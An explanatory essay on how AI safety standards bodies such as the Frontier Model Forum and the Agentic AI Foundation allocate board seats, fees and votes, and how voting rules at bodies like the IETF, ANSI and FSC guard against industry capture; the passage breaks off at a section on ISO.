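# How Open AI Safety Standards Bodies Are Kept Independent of Their Members

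## What standards bodies do and what neutrality means

A standards body writes and maintains shared technical specifications, tests or assessment criteria. The dimensions of shipping containers, the Wi-Fi protocol and the fire rating of a door all come from such bodies. Most are private nonprofits, and the companies a standard will affect usually pay for the work and lend the engineers who draft it.

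Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) now cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how to audit the company that built it, and how AI systems exchange data and instructions with each other. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that firms are unsure which to follow.

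The members who pay for AI standards often sell the systems that the standards describe. They know those systems better than anyone else, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also gain or lose money depending on how the standards are written. Designers of a standards body have to draw on the members' knowledge while limiting their influence. Most of the methods for doing this (board seats, voting rules, legal bars on giving away the body's property) are older than AI.

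### What the bodies produce

A *specification* describes how a product must behave so that other firms' products can work with it. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, took on a specification called TRACE from the software company OPAQUE. TRACE defines a signed record of the software, policies and data classifications in use while an AI agent ran, so that a customer can check the record without trusting the firm that ran the agent.

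A *test method* specifies how to measure something: which questions to put to a model, which tools it may use, and how to score the answers. These details matter because the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore asks evaluators to disclose the tools, resources and methods they used to draw out a model's abilities.

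*Assessment criteria* are used to decide whether a measured result is acceptable, with a pass mark or a list of evidence that an auditor must see. The Appia Foundation, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other members launched in June 2026, plans to produce such criteria. A *certification mark* is a label that a firm may put on its product once an assessor has found that the product meets the criteria. *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, published by the French technology site Clubic, compared Appia's goal to the CE mark on European electrical goods. For many products, the manufacturer applies the CE mark on its own declaration, with no outside tester.

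### How a voluntary text gains force

Firms may ignore a voluntary standard until someone they depend on, often a customer, asks for it. A bank that buys an AI service can require in the contract that the service conform to a named standard, and can then sue for breach if it doesn't. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), partners in the AI supply chain already require evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and vendor evaluations, though the foundation made this claim while launching a project to supply such evidence.

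Governments buy on a larger scale. Faveri and colleagues class procurement under the "power of the purse". They note that AI bills in US state legislatures dealt mainly with the public sector's own use of AI and often added purchasing requirements. A supplier that wants the state's business then has to meet the standard, even if no law requires it to.

Insurers can encourage firms to get certified by refusing to cover those without a certificate, or by charging them more. American fire insurers did this with electrical goods from the 1890s, when they funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. One of Appia's founding members, Armilla AI, is an AI insurer, and Clubic points out that Armilla's business depends on AI systems becoming insurable.

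A standard has the most force when the law relies on it. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, and leaves the technical detail to European standards committees. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how much this delegates to the responsible committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, whose members come mostly from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few have the resources, and some do not know that they can. The European Commission may write its own "common specifications" only if the committee's process fails.

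A committee can also affect the law by failing to produce standards on time. The European standards ran late, and Gardhouse and colleagues identify the delay as a key factor in the EU's decision to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Whether or not anyone delayed on purpose, the regulated firms gained a year or more.

In the United States, demand for AI auditors is creating demand for standards. California has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors need criteria, and whoever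 writes the criteria gains some of the auditors' power. Governor Newsom's advisers seem to have recognised this, since they recommended in November 2026 that the state, not the companies, should set the baseline, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### How wording moves money

An invented case shows how much a single number in a standard can matter. Three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, belong to a standards body that is drafting a safety-testing rule. The draft requires developers to pay an outside laboratory to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A test costs $3 million and delays release by ten weeks. Each company releases two models a year and earns about $5 million a week from a new one. Alder trains its models with 5 units of computation, Birch with 8 and Cedar with 12. Dogwood,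 a start-up outside the body, uses 2.

Suppose the members set the threshold at 6 units. Birch and Cedar each pay $6 million a year for tests and lose twenty weeks of sales, worth $100 million. Alder pays nothing and gains some of the customers who did not want to wait. Alder's engineers will have credible technical reasons for preferring 6, and some of them may be right, since nobody knows exactly at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

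| Threshold | Who must test | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 units | Nobody | All three members, while the public bears the risk |
| 6 units | Birch and Cedar | Alder |
| 4 units | Alder, Birch and Cedar | No member over another; Dogwood escapes the cost |
| 1 unit | All four companies | All three members, if Dogwood cannot afford the test |

The drafters could also leave out the number, as real drafters have done. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the European guidance on accuracy supplies metrics and methods but doesn't set how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which 24 developers have signed and Meta has refused to sign, likewise lets each developer choose the safeguards it considers "appropriate". In the invented case, the drafters could require developers to test models above "an appropriate size". That rule would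 treat Alder, Birch and Cedar alike but wouldn't constrain any of them very much.

This question already applies to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up. The new body would decide which models need evaluation, and Meta and many open-model developers were expected to fall outside the first round, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

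### Two senses of neutrality

*Neutrality between members* means no member can get an outcome that its competitors could not get on the same terms. *Independence from members* means the body can decide against its members' shared interest.

If Alder wins a threshold of 6 units because it holds more votes than its rivals, the body has failed to be neutral. A threshold of 15 units is a failure of independence. Alder, Birch and Cedar may have argued on equal terms and voted unanimously, with full minutes and an impartial chair, but large models still go out untested, and nobody with a vote had a reason to object. A threshold of 1 unit is also a failure of independence, because the members accept a cost they can easily bear in order to impose it on a start-up that cannot. A lack of independence can therefore produce either lax standards or strict ones aimed at outsiders.

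A single vote of this sort proves little, since the members might be right about the risk. *Capture* is a steady bias in a body's decisions towards the interests of those it serves or assesses, so an observer can only see it over a series of decisions.

Announcements of new AI standards projects mostly use "neutral" to mean neutral between members. When OPAQUE gave TRACE to the Linux Foundation, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that "the industry can shape" the standard there and that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". AMD, Intel and Microsoft, which helped to develop TRACE, have good reason to want that assurance about one another. But it gives customers no evidence that the industry's shared idea of proof is good enough. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts protocols that connect AI agents, promised "neutral governance" in the same announcement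 that introduced a director at Amazon's cloud business as its chair. The two statements are compatible, provided that "neutral" only means neutral between members.

Neutrality between members is still worth having, because without it rivals will not adopt a common standard and small members have no protection from large ones. Independence from the members as a whole is harder to achieve and carries risks. If a body rules against all its members at once, they may leave or ignore the standard, which is voluntary. The body may also get technical facts wrong if the people who build the systems stop helping. A sensible design therefore aims to make the body independent enough to survive a decision its members dislike, while keeping their expertise.

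### Legal forms and who controls them

The legal form of a body goes some way towards settling who appoints the people in charge.

A US charity is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It must serve a public purpose, such as science or education, and may not pass its profits to insiders. A board of directors controls it. In many charities the directors choose their own successors, so donors and members have no vote; in others the members elect the board. This legal form helps independence but does not guarantee it, because employees of donor companies may sit on the board.

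A US trade association falls under section 501(c)(6). It may not distribute profits, but its legal purpose is to advance the common business interest of its members, who pay dues and normally elect or appoint the board. It can be strictly neutral between its members, but being independent of them would fit poorly with that purpose.

Many newer AI projects rely on a *host foundation*, a larger nonprofit, for their legal identity, staff and rules. Appia, for example, is hosted by the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The host typically signs the contracts and holds the trademarks, while a committee of paying members or technical contributors decides on the budget and the text. A firm that hands over its project gives up control to a host with no stake in any one vendor, but the project stays within the industry. The Linux Foundation is itself a 501(c)(6) association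 with corporate members.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an association under Swiss law whose members are national standards organisations, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution. Companies cannot vote in ISO, but their staff take part in national committees and help decide the position a country's delegation will take. The International Telecommunication Union is based on a treaty, and governments control it.

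Large developers are active in nearly every kind of standards body. OpenAI says it participates in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Internet Engineering Task Force, the Frontier Model Forum, Appia and four others. A firm active in so many bodies can lose an argument in one and raise it again in another, which smaller companies and consumer groups rarely have the resources to do.

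### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an example of a body whose only members are the firms concerned. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists only these six firms. A university or a consumer group could not qualify, because applicants must show that they can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, that they have safety reviews which could delay or suspend a release, and that they will fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

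The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) association. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its executive director, Chris Meserole, works under an operating board of member representatives, and member fees fund the organization. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. As of December 2025, the board had six seats, one for each firm. The representatives were Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy; and one staff member each from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta.

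The Forum does not certify anything, and its texts are not binding. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports issued by September 2026. By then the Forum had also submitted comments to government agencies, including one on NIST's outline for a testing standard. The Forum states that it does not lobby. Such comments usually do not legally count as lobbying, but they give the Forum a direct way to influence a public text.

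One of the briefs, from May 2025, proposes a threshold at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum presents it as an "emerging industry consensus". Outside biosafety experts took part in the working groups that informed the brief, but they have no seat on the Forum's board. The firms whose models will cross the threshold also oversee the Forum, which proposed where to set it.

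Two changes since 2024 have reduced outside involvement in the Frontier Model Forum. In September 2024 the Forum promised on its *Our mission* page to have a global advisory board drawn from across the field, but two years later the page no longer mentioned one. The Forum also took over the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme funded by the founding firms and several philanthropies, after the fund's original outside manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Neither change looks like a deliberate attempt to exclude outsiders, and someone had to take over the fund when Meridian closed, but each removed a chance for a non-member to disagree.

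The fund's record also counts in the Forum's favour. It supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether AI models can help with practical problems in virus research, and the members own the models that most obviously need such a test. Firms will pay for this work while they share an interest in the answer. A finding that would cost all six members money is a harder case, and nothing in the Forum's published structure lets anyone release it over their joint objection.

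### Three questions for any design

Board seats, guardian boards, asset locks and other ways of protecting a standards body work very differently, but the same three questions apply to each.

Those who can change a standard's text include anyone who can delay a draft, keep a subject off the agenda or replace the people who vote. At the Frontier Model Forum, six companies have this power.

A standards body owns its name, certification marks, copyrights and perhaps a set of secret test questions. If its members can vote to transfer these to themselves or to a friendlier organisation, the rules for drafting its standards do little to keep it independent.

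Members who lose a vote can refuse to pay the next year's fee, and a standards body that expects this may never hold the vote. The Forum delays this risk by requiring new members to commit for at least three years, after which they are free to leave.

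## Board seats, membership fees and votes

The Frontier Model Forum gives each of its six members a board seat. A body with a hundred members can't do that, so many large bodies sell membership in tiers and guarantee seats to members in the most expensive tier. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a good case to study because it publishes its prices and the names of its directors.

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 to look after shared technology for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. AAIF started with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data. Block, a payments company, donated goose, a framework for building agents. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

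These affect safety, although none of them is a safety test. For example, MCP covers how an agent gets permission to use other services, and Nalley (2026) warns in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that attackers can trick users into granting access they didn't mean to give.

AAIF is legally a "directed fund" under the Linux Foundation, according to CDO Magazine. This means a board made up mainly of members decides how the Linux Foundation spends the members' money.

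### What a membership fee buys

In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation offered four kinds of membership. Firms that did not already belong to the Linux Foundation paid between $5,000 and $20,000 more than firms that did.

| Tier | Fee | Seat on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One for each member, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat shared by the whole tier, filled by election |
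| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | None listed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

The eight Platinum places went to the founding firms: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat unless one of the eight leaves or AAIF lifts the limit.

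Board seats at the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) are not proportional to the fees each tier pays. The foundation started with 18 Gold members and announced another 18 in February 2026. At list price, those 36 companies owe a total of $7.2 million and share one seat, while the eight Platinum members owe $2.8 million and have eight seats. The founding Platinum members differ from the Gold members in that they joined first and capped their own tier.

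LF Edge, another Linux Foundation project, which covers computing at the edge of networks, gives its cheaper membership tier more board representation. Its 2021 charter lets each premier member appoint a director and lets general members, the cheaper tier, elect one director for every ten of them, up to three. The same formula would give AAIF's Gold members three seats.

Nonprofits can join AAIF for free as Associates, but Associates have no say in its decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, instead pays to be a Silver member, which lets it take part in working groups and nominate people to committees. To stand for the shared Gold seat, it would have to pay as much as American Express or Huawei and then win an election in which nearly all the voters are companies.

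The day after the launch, members of a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list argued about the fees. Melvin Carvalho called them "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, answered that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. Both have a point. A body has to pay its staff, but it can charge membership fees without guaranteeing board seats to the members who pay the most.

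The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has softened its description of Platinum membership, its top tier. In April 2026, its *Members* page offered Platinum firms influence over "strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", along with "full voting rights" on key decisions. By October, the page offered "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy, and did not mention the budget. Platinum firms kept their guaranteed seats, so only the wording may have changed.

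### Who runs the foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight directors in July 2026. David Nalley of AWS was chair and April Kyle Nassi of Google was treasurer. Anthropic, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI had one director each, and Zhong Wu of Shopify represented the Gold members. Block was entitled to a seat, but the page listed no director from the company. Manik Surtani, who spoke for Block at the launch as its head of open source, is now the foundation's chief technology officer and helps shape which projects join, according to the foundation.

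Some of these companies are mainly users of AI models. Bloomberg builds finance agents on MCP, and Shopify serves merchants. They have reasons to resist a protocol that ties them to one model developer, so the board represents more than the interests of AI labs. But it has no director from a consumer group, a university or a public agency.

As chair, Nalley is supposed to help set the foundation's priorities. A chair usually has a large say over the agenda, which can matter more than a single vote. Nalley knows the subject well from his four years as president of the Apache Software Foundation, whose members are individuals, not companies. He also works for a company that sells the cloud services many agents run on.

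A technical committee sits below the board, with one representative from each Platinum member and none from the other tiers. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee chaired it and a Microsoft employee was co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The committee reviews projects that apply to join. The foundation requires yes votes from more than half of all committee members, or five of the eight, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The governing board then gives final approval. The same eight companies therefore judge a rival's project twice, joined only by the Gold director the second time.

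The procedure also has some protections. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, which AAIF records. A project's backers don't have to be members, and a company can't earn a board seat by donating something valuable. If the committee turns a project down, it must give reasons, and the backers can try again after three months if they have made progress.

The committee's record on fairness between members is encouraging. AAIF now hosts agentgateway, a tool for controlling how agents reach other services, which began at Solo.io, a Silver member. Nalley also says AAIF's neutral structure made possible MCP Apps, a joint extension by OpenAI and Anthropic that launched in January 2026. But the two companies had published their proposal for it in November 2025, before the foundation existed, so they might have finished it without AAIF.

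### What is left to the maintainers

MCP's maintainers, the engineers who review and accept changes, decide what goes into it from day to day. The Linux Foundation's *Participation Agreement* for a similar fund leaves technical oversight to each project's own charter, so a member's fee doesn't buy a vote on the code. Similarly, the Agentic AI Foundation says that it handles infrastructure and visibility for projects that join, while the project team keeps doing the work.

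This separation is useful but incomplete. In February 2026 Nalley wrote that the board was beginning to set the governance structure for its projects, and that formal models for MCP, goose and AGENTS.md were still to come. A board that helps write the maintainers' rules influences their decisions even if it never votes on them. Some people also have both roles. Nick Cooper, for example, is OpenAI's director on the AAIF board and a core maintainer of MCP.

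AAIF's working groups are more open. AAIF started with seven, on subjects such as "security and privacy" and "identity and trust", and let members of every tier take part. At first the chairs came from Platinum and Gold companies. In *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) admitted that the route from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had been "foggy", and announced more opportunities to propose and chair groups. Silver members can now become chairs too. The board and the technical committee still decide what to do with the groups' proposals.

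### Counting the votes

In a hypothetical example, eight AI companies found a standards body and each take a permanent board seat. They add three seats for outsiders, which go to a university, a consumer group and a hospital network. The board decides by simple majority, so a proposal needs six of the eleven votes. AAIF's board would also have eleven seats under the LF Edge formula, but its three extra directors would come from companies too.

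The outsiders propose requiring companies to pay an independent laboratory to test every agent before release. If all eight companies object, the proposal loses by 3 votes to 8. If two of them support it, it still loses, by 5 to 6. Any six founders can pass or block any proposal. When six agree, the three outsiders can argue and ask the secretary to record their objections, but they can't change the result.

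The outside directors' votes matter when the companies disagree. If five companies want one technical format and three want another, the three outside directors can give the five a comfortable win or give the three the six votes they need to win. Outside directors can therefore help keep a board like this neutral between its members. But they can't outvote six companies that share an interest, which is when the public needs an independent board.

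AAIF's nine seats would work in much the same way under a simple majority. Any five Platinum directors could pass a decision without the Gold director, who would need the votes of four Platinum directors to pass one.

Requiring a larger majority gives the outside directors only limited protection. If the hypothetical board required eight votes, the eight companies could still pass anything they all agreed on, and any four of them could block a proposal that the other seven directors supported. If it required nine, the three outsiders could block a proposal by voting together, but so could any three companies.

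Another solution is to divide the board into chambers. Suppose it has twelve seats: four for companies, four for civil society groups and four for independent researchers. A proposal needs a majority in each chamber, which is three of its four votes. Even if two chambers agree completely, they still need three votes from the third. But two directors in one chamber can block a proposal that the other ten support.

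| Proposal | Eleven-seat board, simple majority | Three chambers, majority in each |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap an existing test; only the companies want this | Passes, 8 to 3 | Fails, with 4 for and 8 against |
| Introduce a test; every company objects | Fails, 3 to 8 | Fails, with 8 for and 4 against |
| Introduce a test; half of the companies support it | Passes, 7 to 4 | Fails, with 10 for and 2 against |

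The last row shows that chambers don't always favour the public. When half of the companies support a test, the board dominated by founders adopts it, but the balanced board doesn't. Chambers prevent one side from imposing its will on the others, but they leave each side with *blocking power*, enough votes to stop a decision but not enough to pass one.

Who benefits from blocking power depends on what happens if the board does nothing. Two companies can block a new test indefinitely, but two civil society directors can also protect an existing strict test from every company on the board. If that test lapses after three years unless the board renews it, the two companies can end it by refusing to renew. The designers of a chamber system should therefore consider what happens by default at least as carefully as the number of seats. A new AI standards body starts with few rules or none, so the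 default will usually favor the companies.

### Three other ways to divide power

The best-known chamber system belongs to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has set standards for responsible forestry since 1993 and lets certified producers put its label on wood and paper. Each member joins an environmental, social or economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the voting weight in the general assembly, however many members it has, so timber companies can't increase their chamber's share of the vote by signing up subsidiaries. Each chamber also splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in all three chambers, and each chamber elects four of the twelve directors.

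Companies with blocking power don't always use it. In 2014 the FSC's assembly adopted Motion 65, which called for protecting most of the large undisturbed forest areas on certified land. This was expensive for some logging companies, but the motion could not have passed without support in the economic chamber. One plausible reason for that support is that the label is only useful to timber companies if environmental groups vouch for it. After the vote, members argued for years over how to carry out the motion.

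Greenpeace International, which helped found the FSC, let its membership end in 2018 despite the chambers' equal voting weight. It said it no longer had confidence that the FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection for forests. Its chamber seat had given it a share in a veto over new rules, but much less control over how certifiers applied the existing rules in a particular forest.

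The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, has two classes of director on its board. When it launched in 2021, the board had five directors from member companies and five from the Rust project, where volunteers and company engineers develop the language together. A decision needs a majority of each class. With five in each class, three directors from either one can block a decision.

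This *double majority* also makes it pointless for companies to buy extra seats. If five more companies joined the board, companies would outnumber project directors two to one but would still need three project directors' votes. AAIF could adopt the same rule without removing any Platinum member, by adding a class of directors whom the maintainers elect. The companies could then no longer set the budget or admit a project against the maintainers' wishes.

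A class vote protects a group only to the extent that its directors represent that group. In 2023 the Rust Foundation published a draft trademark policy that many Rust programmers thought far too restrictive, even though people from the project had helped to prepare it. After an outcry, the foundation resumed work on the draft. A double majority also doesn't prevent a project director from working for a member company. Maintainers may defend good engineering against a company's commercial plans, but they are still technical insiders and don't represent the patients or bank customers affected by an agent's mistakes.

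The Partnership on AI put civil society on its board. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016 as a nonprofit to study the effects of AI and recommend good practice, and promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. On a board with six of each that needs seven votes to pass a decision, the companies need at least one outside vote to pass anything, but can block anything if they vote together. The equal split is like a weaker version of voting in separate chambers, because a single director who changes sides can decide the result.

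Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it left mainly because it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and because civil society groups had a shrinking role in the organisation. It also disagreed with other members over facial recognition, as it wanted an outright ban on uses that enable mass surveillance.

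The Partnership's recommendations are not binding, so a company could lose an argument there and carry on as before. Access Now did not complain that companies had outvoted it. A fair share of the votes gives outside directors little leverage unless they control something the companies need, such as a certification mark. The resignation is one organisation's verdict, and many other civil society groups stayed, but it is a warning to new bodies that plan to advertise a balanced board while publishing only voluntary advice.

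### What forty initiatives had in common

The most extensive criticism of balanced boards comes from outside AI. In 2020 the nonprofit MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, based on about ten years of research on multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, sometimes with governments. The report compares the rules for membership, decisions, monitoring and complaints at 40 international initiatives in areas such as farming, mining, clothing and digital rights. It also draws on earlier research and participants' experience.

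Researchers found that only about one in eight standards initiatives had a governing body that included representatives of the people the standards are meant to protect, such as plantation workers or families who live beside a mine. In the rest, professional campaigners usually spoke for them, if anyone did. A campaigning organisation may do this well, but it has its own funders and priorities, and it can accept a compromise that the people it speaks for would have refused.

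MSI Integrity also argued that equal seats do not give members equal power. Companies can send paid specialists to every meeting, while a small charity may have one person covering several initiatives. Even without a formal veto, companies can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. The study concluded that such initiatives can be useful for dialogue and learning, but that governments and the public should not rely on them to protect human rights.

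ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, presents voluntary standards as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. On this reasonable view, it is fair to judge an initiative against what would have happened without it, but not against the work of a labour inspectorate. In many countries, the alternative would have been no inspection at all.

This answer weakens the study's conclusion about results more than its findings about boards. Comparing rules can't show how many workers were better or worse off, and evidence that the initiatives helped is lacking partly because there has been little good measurement. But the finding that too few affected people sit on governing bodies doesn't depend on difficult estimates of impact, since anyone can check who sits on them.

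This shortage is harder to fix in AI because the people an unsafe AI agent might harm are scattered across the world, and most don't yet know they will be affected. A mine's neighbours, by contrast, can elect someone to speak for them. A standards body could ask patient groups, trade unions or consumer associations to nominate directors, then pay those directors and give them a few staff of their own. One Platinum fee at AAIF would probably cover a couple of analysts.

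## How the text of a standard is decided

Most standards bodies leave the wording of a standard to technical committees, so even a board with strong consumer directors may have little say over what the standard requires. Separate rules cover who may propose a text, who drafts it, who may comment, who votes and who hears an appeal. The group that votes to approve the text is called the *consensus body*.

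ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, so it doesn't require unanimity. Someone has to decide which opposition is sustained and which interests are important. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, relies on a chair's judgement, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) limits how many voters may come from one side, and ISO counts the votes of countries.

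| Step | IETF | ANSI | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Anyone can post a draft | Anyone can approach an accredited developer, which announces new projects publicly | National bodies and ISO committees; two-thirds of voting countries must agree |
| Draft | An open working group | The developer's committee or staff | Experts whom national bodies nominate |
| Comment | Anyone, on public mailing lists | Anyone, for 30 to 60 days | Mostly through national bodies |
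| Approve | A chair judges "rough consensus", then a steering group reviews the text | Typically two-thirds of votes, in a balanced committee | Two-thirds of participating countries, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Appeal | Any participant | Anyone the decision materially affects | National bodies |

### Individuals and rough consensus

The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, and joining a mailing list is free. In 2025 it started a working group on signals that website owners can use to state how AI companies may use their pages. An engineer from an AI company and a newspaper's lawyer can argue there on the same terms, although their employers may be paying for their time.

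A working group revises a draft until its chair thinks the draft is ready and asks for final objections. If the chair finds rough consensus, the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment. A steering group of about fifteen "area directors" then reviews the text, and any one of them can hold it up by raising an objection that must be answered.

Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. The chair isn't supposed to decide by counting the people on each side. Five people in favour and a hundred against could still amount to rough consensus if the hundred keep repeating a point that the group has already considered and answered. A company should therefore gain nothing by sending fifty employees to a meeting. This safeguard depends heavily on the chair,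 who may find a crowd hard to ignore and usually works for a company too.

Area directors appoint the chairs, and a nominating committee selects the area directors. The IETF fills the committee's ten voting places by lottery from volunteers who have taken part recently, and no more than two of the ten may share an employer. If one company supplied 40 of 100 volunteers, a lottery without the cap would give it four places on average, but the cap limits it to two. Because the draw is random, the company also can't know in advance whom to lobby. The Internet Architecture Board must then confirm the committee's choice of area directors.

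The cap protects neutrality between employers much better than it protects independence from the industry, because five large AI companies could supply all ten voters without exceeding it.

A participant who disagrees with a chair's decision can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Architecture Board. The Internet Society, the IETF's parent nonprofit, hears a further appeal only if the participant claims that the rules themselves are unfair. The people who decide these appeals come from the same community as the chair, but anyone can check their reasoning against the public mailing-list archive.

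Answering every objection takes time, especially when money is at stake. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming commercial and the IETF was slowing down. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was, then compared proposed standards with documents the IETF publishes without endorsing as standards. Overwork or difficult engineering should delay both, but companies have more reason to fight over a standard. Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards but had no comparable effect on the other documents. Simcoe attributed much of the slowdown to conflict over who would gain. His study measures delay, so it can't show whether the resulting standards were worse.

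*Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu, 1990) examined committee decisions between rival computer and telecommunications technologies and tested which features of the competing coalitions predicted the result. Coalitions of larger firms tended to win, as did those that submitted more written contributions or whose buyers had more market weight. The sample was small, and firms may have written more because their designs were better. Still, the result suggests that a charity with a vote but no engineer to draft text is at a serious disadvantage.

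### The one-third rule

ANSI accredits organisations that write standards and approves their work as American National Standards, but it writes none itself. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles, went through this process.

ANSI's *Essential Requirements* tell standards developers to sort voters into *interest categories*, which are groups with a similar stake, such as producers, users and the general public. No category should have more than one-third of the members of a consensus body for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. In a body of twelve, AI developers could hold at most four seats if the standard is about safety and six if it isn't, so they have an incentive to describe a test as measuring "quality" or "performance".

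If four of the twelve members are AI developers and everyone votes, the effect of the one-third rule depends on how many votes a text needs to pass.

| Threshold | Votes needed | Can the other eight pass a text alone? | Can the four developers block it? | Allies the developers need to pass their own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | Yes, with one to spare | No | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | Yes, if all eight agree | Only with one ally | 4 |
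| Three-quarters | 9 | No | Yes | 5 |

On a body with four developers and eight other members, a two-thirds voting threshold lets the eight impose a test that every developer opposes. Raising the threshold to three-quarters lets the four developers block the test, even though they hold the same number of seats.

Abstentions and low turnout can also change the result. In ANSI's example of adequate approval, a majority of the members vote and two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions, say yes. Suppose a committee has four developers and eight other members. If the developers oppose a test and one of the eight abstains, the test gets 7 of 11 votes, or 64%, and fails. If only three of the eight vote, the developers need just one of them to pass their own text, by 5 votes to 2. Low turnout therefore favours companies that can pay someone to vote every time.

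The rule also depends on putting people in the right category. A consultant paid mainly by AI developers might sit as a member of the general public. A software company that builds products on other firms' models counts as a user, but may want cheap testing as much as AI developers do. ANSI treats the one-third limit as a criterion for balance and allows some exceptions. A standards body that can't fill its public seats has to keep recruiting, but doesn't always have to stop work.

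ANSI also requires the developer of a standard to respond to each objection in writing and to show unresolved objections to the voters so that they can change their votes. An objector can then appeal to the developer and afterwards to ANSI. ANSI's appeals deal with whether the developer followed the procedure, so an objector whose only complaint is that the committee got the science wrong is unlikely to succeed.

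### The steel industry's votes

A balanced committee offers little protection if an unbalanced meeting can overrule it. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed that the code approve plastic too. One of NFPA's expert panels agreed, but the proposal still needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote.

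In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court described how steel companies recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees. Allied Tube alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that made no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the steel companies would have lost by about 164 to 390 without them.

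Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them. The voting rules for the annual meeting were at fault because they didn't limit how many people from one employer could vote, and they had no waiting period long enough to keep out people who joined for one vote. The appeal rule also failed, because the board considered only whether anyone had broken a rule. Allied Tube was held liable only through an antitrust suit.

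### Countries and their delegations

ISO gives each country one vote, but companies can still influence the national bodies that cast those votes, as happened when ISO voted on Microsoft's Office format in 2007 and 2008.

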